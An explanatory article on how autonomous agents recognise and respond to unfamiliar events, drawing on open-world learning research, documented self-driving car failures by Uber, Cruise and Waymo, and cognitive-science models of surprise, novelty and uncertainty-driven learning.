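# How autonomous AI agents can recognise unfamiliar events and respond quickly, and what cognitive science contributes

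## What is an unfamiliar event for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, household robots, and programs that use a language model to do work on a computer. Designers prepare an agent for the conditions they expect it to face by training it on examples, writing rules for it, or giving it a model to plan with. An unfamiliar event is one for which this preparation gives no adequate response. The agent then has no suitable action to choose, or it chooses a wrong one as if the situation were normal.

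Research on this problem goes by several names, including open-world learning, novelty handling and out-of-distribution detection. Cognitive science, the study of the mind across psychology, neuroscience and computer science, is relevant because people often cope with unfamiliar events that machines fail to handle. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, point out that adults cope well in situations completely new to them, even when the stakes are high and time is short.

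More careful design would reduce such events but could not eliminate them. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons. People will invent new objects after the system is in use, and its owners may not install the updates. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. A successful product is used in places its developers did not know. The possible combinations of actions and conditions grow exponentially, beyond what any testing tool can cover. Attackers look for weaknesses that nobody prepared for. Marron and colleagues add that safety, cost or ethics will often require the system to respond correctly the first time.

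### The agent loop and the closed-world assumption

Wray and colleagues describe an agent's decisions as a loop. The agent receives an observation from its sensors and derives internal features from it, which for a car might be the edges of the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A rule called a policy then maps the observation and features to an action, such as steering or braking. The action changes the world, a new observation arrives, and the loop repeats. The policy can come from reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), planning, instruction, or an engineer who writes it by hand. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to their actions, and use it to compare the likely results of several actions before taking one.

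Most methods for building these parts rely on the closed-world assumption that conditions in use will resemble conditions in training. For classifiers, *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) defines this as the assumption that every class that appears in testing or application also appeared in training. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) express the assumption statistically as P<sub>test</sub> = P<sub>train</sub>, meaning that test data and training data come from the same probability distribution, and call it often unrealistic. Good results on test data are evidence of good performance after release while the assumption holds, but little evidence once it fails.

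*Work Agents* (2026) places the tasks of language-model agents on a range from those with a predefined task world to those where the agent discovers the task world as it works. For example, a request may name the relevant files in a software repository, or the agent may have to find them. The agent may also have to find out what other people have changed and which actions it is authorised to take. An agent that has to discover most of its task world constantly meets unknown objects, so it cannot treat each one as an emergency.

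### Design scope and three ways of falling outside it

An agent could meet infinitely many situations, but its developers have finite money and time, so they make assumptions. For example, a team building a self-driving car for North America may reasonably train it only to drive on the right. Wray and colleagues use the term "design scope" for the set of situations covered by these assumptions, both explicit and implicit. They distinguish three ways a situation can fall outside the design scope and give a driving example of each.

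The mildest kind of unfamiliar event is an out-of-distribution situation, in which familiar features take values or combinations that the training data did not contain. Suppose developers train a car on roads with speed limits mostly below 100 mph, and someone then asks it to drive much faster. The car already represents speed, lane position and distance, and only the value of speed is new. It can recognise that the situation is unfamiliar by comparing its current speed with the range it met in training, but it lacks policy knowledge that it could apply with confidence at that speed.

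This use of "out of distribution" is narrower than usual. Sinha and colleagues find no generally agreed definition in machine learning, where engineers tend to use the term for any failure to generalise. They distinguish several kinds of shift in the data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer stays the same, as when a drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. In a concept shift, that relation changes, as when worn actuators no longer move the drone the way its learned model predicts. Wray and colleagues instead start from the features available to the agent.

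For example, a camera-based lane-following system trained without any snow might have to drive on a snowy road. The camera image still contains useful information, and a human driver could often make out the road from it. But the situation falls outside the system's designed features, because the designers provided none for snow or for a lane hidden beneath it. According to Wray and colleagues, such an agent still has some limited capacity to recognise and respond to the situation. For instance, it might detect that its lane estimates have become erratic but have no way to represent the cause.

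*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition systems, warns that unknown inputs may not appear uncertain to a learning system. Sinha and colleagues also note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on inputs unlike their training data. The lane-following car, for example, could steer by a snowbank and still report high confidence.

In the last case, the agent's observations do not contain the relevant fact. Suppose a car driving near an active volcano has sensors that cannot distinguish lava from rock. Both produce the same observation, and therefore the same features and the same plan for driving around the obstacle. Better features or a better policy would not help, because the observation contains no information about the difference. The car could learn of the danger only indirectly, from someone else's warning or from damage to its tyres, and by the time the tyres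 are damaged it may be too late. Wray and colleagues consider the chances of survival and adaptation in such cases quite limited.

The division is conceptual, and Wray and colleagues built no agent to test it. They observe that reinforcement-learning research has concentrated on out-of-distribution situations and paid much less attention to missing features and missing observations. How an event is classified also depends on the agent. A blizzard would merely be out of distribution for a car that has a feature for snow but has rarely driven in it.

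### Unfamiliar to which agent, and for which task?

Whether an object or event is unfamiliar depends on the agent that meets it. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four cases. A thing is not novel to an agent that has met it before and remembers it. Nor is it novel if the agent had already derived it from what it knew, say by combining two familiar patterns, before ever meeting it. It is novel if the agent could derive it only by reasoning for longer than is practical, or if the agent could not infer it at all. Novelty therefore depends partly on time, so a situation that an agent could work out in an hour may be unfamiliar when it has two seconds. It also depends on memory, since an agent that stores nothing will find the same object novel every time.

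Whether an event is unfamiliar depends as much on the task as on the agent's knowledge. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021) distinguishes the world, what the agent observes of it, and how the agent interprets that observation. The agent has access to the state of the world, w, only through an observation x = P(w), where P represents all the sensing and signal processing applied to w. The framework then defines three kinds of novelty.

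- World novelty: a state w′ differs from every world state in past experience by more than a threshold. In symbols, min D<sub>w</sub>(w, w′) > δ<sub>w</sub>, where the minimum runs over all past states w and D<sub>w</sub> measures dissimilarity.
- Observation novelty: the same test, with the dissimilarity measured between what P returns for the two states and with a threshold of its own.
- Agent novelty: the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state that stands for "novel".

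Regret measures the agent's performance as the loss from its action minus the loss the best action would have produced. Both the dissimilarity measure and the thresholds depend on the task. The world, the agent's observations, what it registers and its regret can each change without the others. For example, a faulty sensor can produce a strange observation when the world hasn't changed, an agent can fail to register a change that its sensors record, and a change it does register may not increase its regret.

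Boult and colleagues work this out using CartPole, a standard simulated exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity (9.8) or the strength of its own push (10). Their agent simulates what each push would do one step ahead and picks the better one, but it never updates the values its simulation uses.

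When the strength of the push changes, the pole no longer moves as the simulation predicts. The gap between predicted and observed states grows with the size of the change, so the change is visible in the four numbers. Yet over a wide range of strengths the agent balances the pole as well as before, probably because it only has to choose which way to push, and it can still choose correctly when the simulation is wrong about how far the pole will swing. Performance collapses only when the push is too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately throws the pole past the limit. Reasonable changes to gravity are also harmless. A steady sideways force on the cart changes which way the agent should push, and performance falls as the force grows.

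For a change that is invisible and does matter, hang a pendulum above the pole, leave it out of the observations, and let it strike the pole now and then. Just before a strike the four numbers look like those of any ordinary moment. The agent may take the best action that they allow and still lose the pole. Judged on what it could observe, it has nothing to regret; judged by an observer with access to the whole state of the world, there was a better action. The agent can detect the jolt afterwards, but it has no observation of the thing that caused it. (A second cart, equally unseen and never touching the first, could change in any way at all without consequence.)

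A detector that reports every change in the push would therefore be accurate but of little use for the task. The same holds in robotics, where Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot rather than the accuracy of one learned component, because what matters is whether an odd input leads to a bad decision.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They define a relevant environmental change as one that breaks an assumption behind a previously successful strategy while the task's instruction and test of success stay the same. For example, an agent may save its results in a particular directory on the unstated assumption that it has permission to write there. If someone makes the directory read-only, that strategy fails. The change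 would not affect an agent that completes the task without writing to the directory.

### The stages of a response

Researchers on open worlds usually divide the handling of a change into three parts. Muhammad and colleagues call these detecting, characterising and accommodating the change, while Singh and colleagues call them recognising, diagnosing and revising. Neither division has a separate step for what the agent does while it is still working out what has happened. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) proposes an independent module for this step. The module monitors the agent's observations and intended actions and determines whether an emergency is imminent. If so, it replaces the policy's actions over the next few time steps with a newly generated sequence, because the ordinary policy has no appropriate response and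 any world model has also become unreliable.

In *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should get better at handling adverse events by encountering them, as an immune system does, rather than merely withstand them.

An example from *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) can illustrate these five stages. An underwater vehicle built to work near the surface in one coastal area strays into a region with strong currents, unfamiliar kelp and distorted sonar reflections.

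- Recognition: the vehicle registers that it is veering to the right when its controller predicts a straight course.
- Diagnosis: it works out which assumption has failed. A cross current could explain the veering, and so could a misaligned propeller.
- First response: it does something to limit the danger, such as slowing down or moving away from rocks.
- Adaptation: it changes its plan, policy or world model so that it can still complete the mission, for instance by using a controller that takes the current into account.
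- Learning for next time: it keeps the correction, so that the next strong current costs it less.

The order of these stages is not fixed. An agent often has to make a first response before any diagnosis, and the CartPole agent with the altered push coped without even recognising the change. The stages also have different requirements. Wray and colleagues list eight for a good response, from surviving the event to improving after a few exposures, and an agent can meet some of them while failing others.

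### Why retraining does not solve the problem

Langley describes an agent that has an architecture, expertise that works acceptably in a range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have degraded its performance. The agent's problem is to find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Test designers have since sorted such changes into eight types, and Langley's description applies to all of them.

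Relearning everything from scratch would be a poor response to an unfamiliar event. Langley assumes that only some aspects of the environment change and that expertise is modular, so most of what the agent knows remains correct and relearning it wastes time. Reinforcement learning may need millions of repeated runs, which is impractical for a physical vehicle with no simulator of its new surroundings. Langley also assumes that the changes last long enough to make learning worthwhile. This excludes brief events, such as a load falling from a lorry, which require a response but end before the agent could use any revised expertise.

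*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) contrasts real-time adaptation with current practice in self-driving cars, where companies collect data from large numbers of similar vehicles, developers retrain the software, and all the vehicles receive the new version. The update can help every car that later meets the same event, but the car meeting it now has to recognise the change and adapt by itself, in real time. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish three timescales: decisions in real time, a whole episode such as one delivery, and the longer cycle in which engineers evaluate and retrain the robot's models offline.

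Systems also differ in who starts the learning. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* uses "open-world learning" for systems that detect new classes but wait for people to label them and for engineers to start the update. It uses "open-world continual learning" for agents that start learning on their own after deployment. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) want agents of the second kind, which would gather their own training data by interacting with people, other agents and the environment, much as a person learns on the job.

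## What has happened when self-driving cars met unfamiliar events?

When something goes wrong with a self-driving car on a public road in the United States, investigators and regulators publish much of what they learn. Their documents help to distinguish two failures that can look alike to a bystander. A car may fail to recognise what is in front of it, or it may recognise the problem and still do the wrong thing. The earlier cases involve Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023. The later ones all involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, partly because it is the largest operator.

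### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the system never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the automated system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system then kept changing its classification of her, and therefore its prediction of her path.

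| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
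| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system had a category for pedestrians, but its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and previously recorded positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary. It also assumed that unknown objects, which it classed as "other", were stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. As a result, it was less cautious when it was uncertain what an object was.

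The car had enough time to stop. It was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a rough calculation from the braking limits in its software gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet at that speed. The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within those limits.

The system's response also failed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, called "action suppression", while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because it was not designed to use maximum braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling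 at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, so these results are probably optimistic. But they show how a late response can still help, because a car that slows down arrives later, by which time the pedestrian may have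 moved clear.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when that could only reduce the force of a collision rather than prevent it. Uber also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving. Keeping the history helps with any moving object the software cannot classify, so it is a more general fix for recognition than a rule about jaywalkers.

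### Cruise, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, misjudged a collision in San Francisco and dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, as the Cyprus Mail reported.

Pulling over is a fallback, a response that designers choose in advance for situations the car cannot handle. It is sensible after most collisions because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is caught on or under the car. A car can use a fallback without understanding everything that has happened, but it has to recognise whether the fallback is safe.

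### Floodwater: detecting the danger and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall notice filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

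Unlike the Uber car, this one had correctly identified the hazard, but its response was inadequate. Waymo told the regulator that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The risk that traffic behind may not stop in time on a fast road may have influenced the design, but Waymo gave no cause in the filing. It also did not state how many seconds the car had between detecting the water and entering it.

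The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall notice on 6 May. The restrictions made a car less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve how it would respond to one. A month later, floods in Atlanta caught several cars despite the restrictions. AccuWeather described one that stalled with water near its headlights, and another that drove through flooded streets several times before leaving its passenger, a newspaper reporter, stranded. Waymo paused service in six cities.

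Waymo's cars had the same problem in San Francisco during a storm on 18 November 2026. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five cars stopped on flooded streets, and Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Some of these cars may have stopped by design, which would be an improvement on San Antonio, but CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described at least one as disabled.

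Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Seven months after San Antonio, the company still relied on people to read the forecast and keep the cars off the road.

### The San Francisco blackout: too many cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. A car may also ask a person to confirm that it can go, according to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

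These requests go to remote assistance staff, who advise the car but do not steer it. Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that only a separate US-based team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The agents' advice can also be wrong. Every company in a Senate inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office wrote that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

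Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout, so the planned response often worked. But Waymo told California's utilities regulator that a car that asked for confirmation would wait for an answer. According to a Waymo product director quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well at first but struggled more as the blackout continued into the evening. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

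A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes one minute, so 70 agents can answer 70 a minute, and that 100 arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car in line will wait more than four minutes. On an ordinary day, cars meet difficult situations at different times, but a blackout presents the same situation to hundreds of cars at once. Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

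*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported from a city hearing that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the outage. The stopped cars got in the way of other vehicles, including emergency crews. San Francisco told the regulator of three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Robotaxis also blocked one another. To clear such a jam, staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS.

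Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then gave the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could link a dark signal to an outage and cross with less hesitation. It also began to revise its rules for when cars request confirmation, which dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. These changes should reduce the number of requests in another blackout. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried about an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in the same Cyprus Mail article that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both wanted additional permit requirements for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size.

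### Closed lanes, traffic officers and school buses

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into road works in 2026. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice covering 3,871 vehicles, describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better cone detection would not help if a car had already detected the cones but gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

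Waymo's software update, which reached every affected car by 29 June, addressed both explanations. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, where previously they had to be certain. Waymo had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety, Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November and noted that the new incidents had happened after corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California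 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes but had not finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

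The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280, known as a traffic break, can be unfamiliar to human drivers too. Officers turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He could respond safely without knowing what the officers were doing. This is one driver's recollection, though, and his claim that other drivers would certainly do the same is an assumption.

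Waymo filed another recall on 19 November over intersections where officers direct traffic by hand, following a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing the filing, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and crashed. The car had recognised the instruction but, as in Tempe, the software did not retain information it still needed. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

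Waymo's cars also had trouble with stopped school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that cars which had stopped for a bus, or were stopping for one, could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update had fixed the fault, because most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

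### How do these failures compare with Waymo's overall safety record?

Waymo claims that its cars, when driving without a human driver, have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes per mile than human-driven vehicles and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* noted that Waymo had backed an earlier study that also found lower crash rates.

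Newspaper analyses of federal data give some independent support for Waymo's safety claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. Another analysis by the newspaper found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's cars caused no injuries. Neither finding tests the company's comparison with human drivers.

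The failures are rare relative to the distance driven. Waymo's cars were covering more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, they would have driven over 20 million miles between 11 April and 18 May, when the 13 construction-zone entries in the June recall occurred. The failure rate per freeway mile would be higher, since only part of that distance was on freeways.

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still handle unfamiliar events poorly, because most miles are ordinary. The crash rate also leaves out some of the harm, such as when a car delays a fire engine or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's percentages combine all its driverless miles, so they do not show whether its cars do better or worse than people in a flood, a blackout or a construction zone.

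## How do people and animals notice that their world has changed?

Like the driver at the police traffic break, people can often tell that something is unusual before they know what it is. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this ability in people and animals for about a century. Some of their explanations are equations, which a machine could also use.

### The orienting response

When a dog hears an unexpected noise, it stops what it is doing, pricks up its ears and turns towards the sound. Psychologists call this the orienting response. In people it includes changes that are hard to see, such as slightly sweaty palms and wider pupils. If the noise repeats and nothing follows from it, the response weakens and eventually disappears, a process called habituation.

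In the middle of the twentieth century, the Soviet psychophysiologist Evgeny Sokolov showed that tired senses cannot fully explain habituation. After people had habituated to a tone, their response returned when the tone became quieter or when the next tone failed to come on time. A tired ear should not respond more strongly to a weaker sound or to silence. Sokolov concluded that the brain stores a model of the repeated stimulus, including its timing, compares each new input with it, and suppresses the response unless the two differ.

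In Sokolov's account, people can notice an event without yet knowing what it is, because they need only a record of what is normal and some measure of difference from it. But a mismatch alone gives little information about what has changed or whether it matters.

### Surprise, Bayesian surprise and novelty

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure the error in a prediction, and some of these also account for the observer's confidence. Others measure the probability that the environment has changed, or how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs.

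The most common definition, Shannon surprise, depends only on how improbable the observation was:

surprise = −log p(observation)

Here p is the probability the observer assigned to the observation beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits.

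Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation shifts the observer's beliefs:

Bayesian surprise = Σ before(h) × log [before(h) / after(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h the observer is considering, and "before" and "after" are the probabilities of each hypothesis before and after the observation. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the beliefs stay the same.

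A coin toss shows the difference. If you know that a coin is fair, heads has a surprise of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of zero, because you learn nothing about the coin. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 10 per cent. Heads still has a probability of one half and a surprise of 1 bit. But seeing heads raises the probability that you hold the first coin from 50 to 90 per cent, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 0.74 bits.

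An agent that reacted to Shannon surprise alone would never stop reacting to random static on a screen, because every frame is improbable. The agent's Bayesian surprise, however, would fall towards zero once it had learned that the static was random.

Novelty measures how rarely the observer has met something, whether or not they expected it this time. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define it for an experiment with 11 images:

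novelty of an image = −log [(times seen + 1) / (total images seen + 11)]

The added 1 and 11 represent one viewing of each image before the experiment. After 100 viewings in the experiment, an image that has appeared 30 times has a novelty of 1.3, and one that has not appeared has 4.7, using natural logarithms. The measure depends on relative frequency, so an image becomes more novel the longer it goes unseen.

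Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise with a fridge. If your flatmate sends it for repair without telling you, the empty space in the kitchen is both novel and surprising. If you knew about the repair, the space is only novel. Familiar things in the wrong places are surprising but not novel, and Xu and colleagues designed an experiment around this case.

### Familiar pictures in the wrong places

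The experiment was a maze made of pictures. A participant saw an image with four grey discs below it and clicked on a disc to move to another image. Seven images formed a path to a goal image, and three more were traps. From each image on the path, one disc led onward, two led to a trap, and one left the participant on the same image. The researchers showed the 12 participants all the images beforehand and told them to find the shortest route to the goal, but did not explain the layout.

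Random clicking would take about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average the first time, even though they had no sign of progress, and then fewer than 20 in each of the next four rounds. Xu and colleagues then swapped two of the images on the path without telling anyone. The participants knew both images well, but each now appeared where they expected the other. They took 68 clicks on average to find the goal again, fewer than at the start because they still made the right choices in the parts of the maze that had not changed.

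The researchers compared 13 algorithms to see which best explained the clicks. The best one treated novelty as a kind of reward, so it favoured rarely seen images, and used surprise to control how fast it learned. Its learning rate, meaning how far each new experience changed its estimates, was 0.06 after an expected move and more than eight times higher after a very surprising one. It correctly predicted 56 per cent of the choices in the first round after the swap, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

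This algorithm had a world model of where each click would lead. When Xu and colleagues fitted the algorithm to the participants' choices, it relied mostly on learned habits and made little use of the world model for planning. The world model was mainly useful for detecting surprises, which sped up the learning of habits. An AI agent's world model might therefore be useful for detecting surprises even if it is too crude to plan with.

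Novelty and surprise also change at different speeds. A familiar move can become surprising as soon as the maze changes, but an image seen a hundred times stays familiar for a long time. A detector that tracked only image novelty would have missed the swap. In brain recordings from ten of the participants, electrical activity began to vary with novelty about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, and with surprise at about 300 milliseconds.

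The maze experiment tested only twelve people in one maze, which is a narrow basis for a general theory. Its traps also made novelty unusually useful, because participants saw the trap images so often that anything novel was likely to be closer to the goal. But *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) also found that novelty-seeking explained most people's exploration best, followed by information-seeking. The researchers fitted four algorithms to two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. These results concern people searching for a reward, and an attraction to novelty could be dangerous in other situations, such as on a flooded road.

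### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

If a weather forecast is usually right four days out of five, one error is no reason to stop trusting it, but ten in a row suggest that something has changed. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, call the known unreliability of a prediction "expected uncertainty". They use "unexpected uncertainty" for the doubt that arises when errors are too large or too frequent for that unreliability to explain.

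A single error can come from chance or from a real change in the world. Lawson, Bisby and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty*, give the example of a person whose regular morning coffee makes them sick one day. They could give up coffee or dismiss the day as a one-off. Someone who always dismisses such errors will be slow to notice real changes, while someone who never does will keep abandoning correct beliefs.

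Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with one chemical, acetylcholine, and unexpected uncertainty with another, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). Noradrenaline comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem with connections throughout the brain, so a burst of activity there could affect many regions at once. According to this theory, the burst acts as an interrupt that weakens the influence of existing expectations and gives more weight to sensory information, so that the brain can replace a model that no longer works.

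### How far should one observation move a belief?

Nassar and colleagues (2010) developed a model that turns this distinction into a rule for learning. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, used it to study people who repeatedly predicted where a missile would land on a line from 0 to 300. The landing places varied randomly around an average, and now and then the average jumped to a new place without warning. The model updates its belief about the average as follows:

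new belief = old belief + learning rate × (observation − old belief)

learning rate = W + (1 − W) × T

W is the probability that a change has just occurred. T, the relative uncertainty, is the share of the uncertainty about the next observation that comes from not knowing the average well rather than from random noise.

Suppose the belief is 100, the next missile lands at 160, and T is 0.2. If W is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the belief moves by 0.28 × 60 = 16.8, to 116.8. The model treats the observation mostly as noise. If W is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the model almost entirely replaces its old belief, moving it to 155.2.

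The model calculates W by comparing two explanations of the observation:

W = H × p(observation if changed) / [H × p(observation if changed) + (1 − H) × p(observation if unchanged)]

H is the hazard rate, or how often changes happen, and was 0.08 in this task. After a change, the missiles could land anywhere on the line, so each place has a probability of about 1 in 300. The probability without a change depends on the noise. In the noisier half of the task, the landing places had a standard deviation of 25, so a miss of 60 was unusual but possible. With T at 0.2, the formula gives a W of about 0.17, and the belief moves to about 120. In the other half, the standard deviation was 10, so the same miss gives a W of almost exactly 1, and the belief moves to 160.

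T matters most just after a change. When the model assigns a probability of one to a jump in the average, it replaces its old belief with the latest observation, and T becomes one half. If nothing further suggests a change, T falls to a third after the next observation, then a quarter, and so on. This makes the belief a simple average of everything observed since the change. The model therefore learns quickly from the first few observations after a change and more slowly from later ones.

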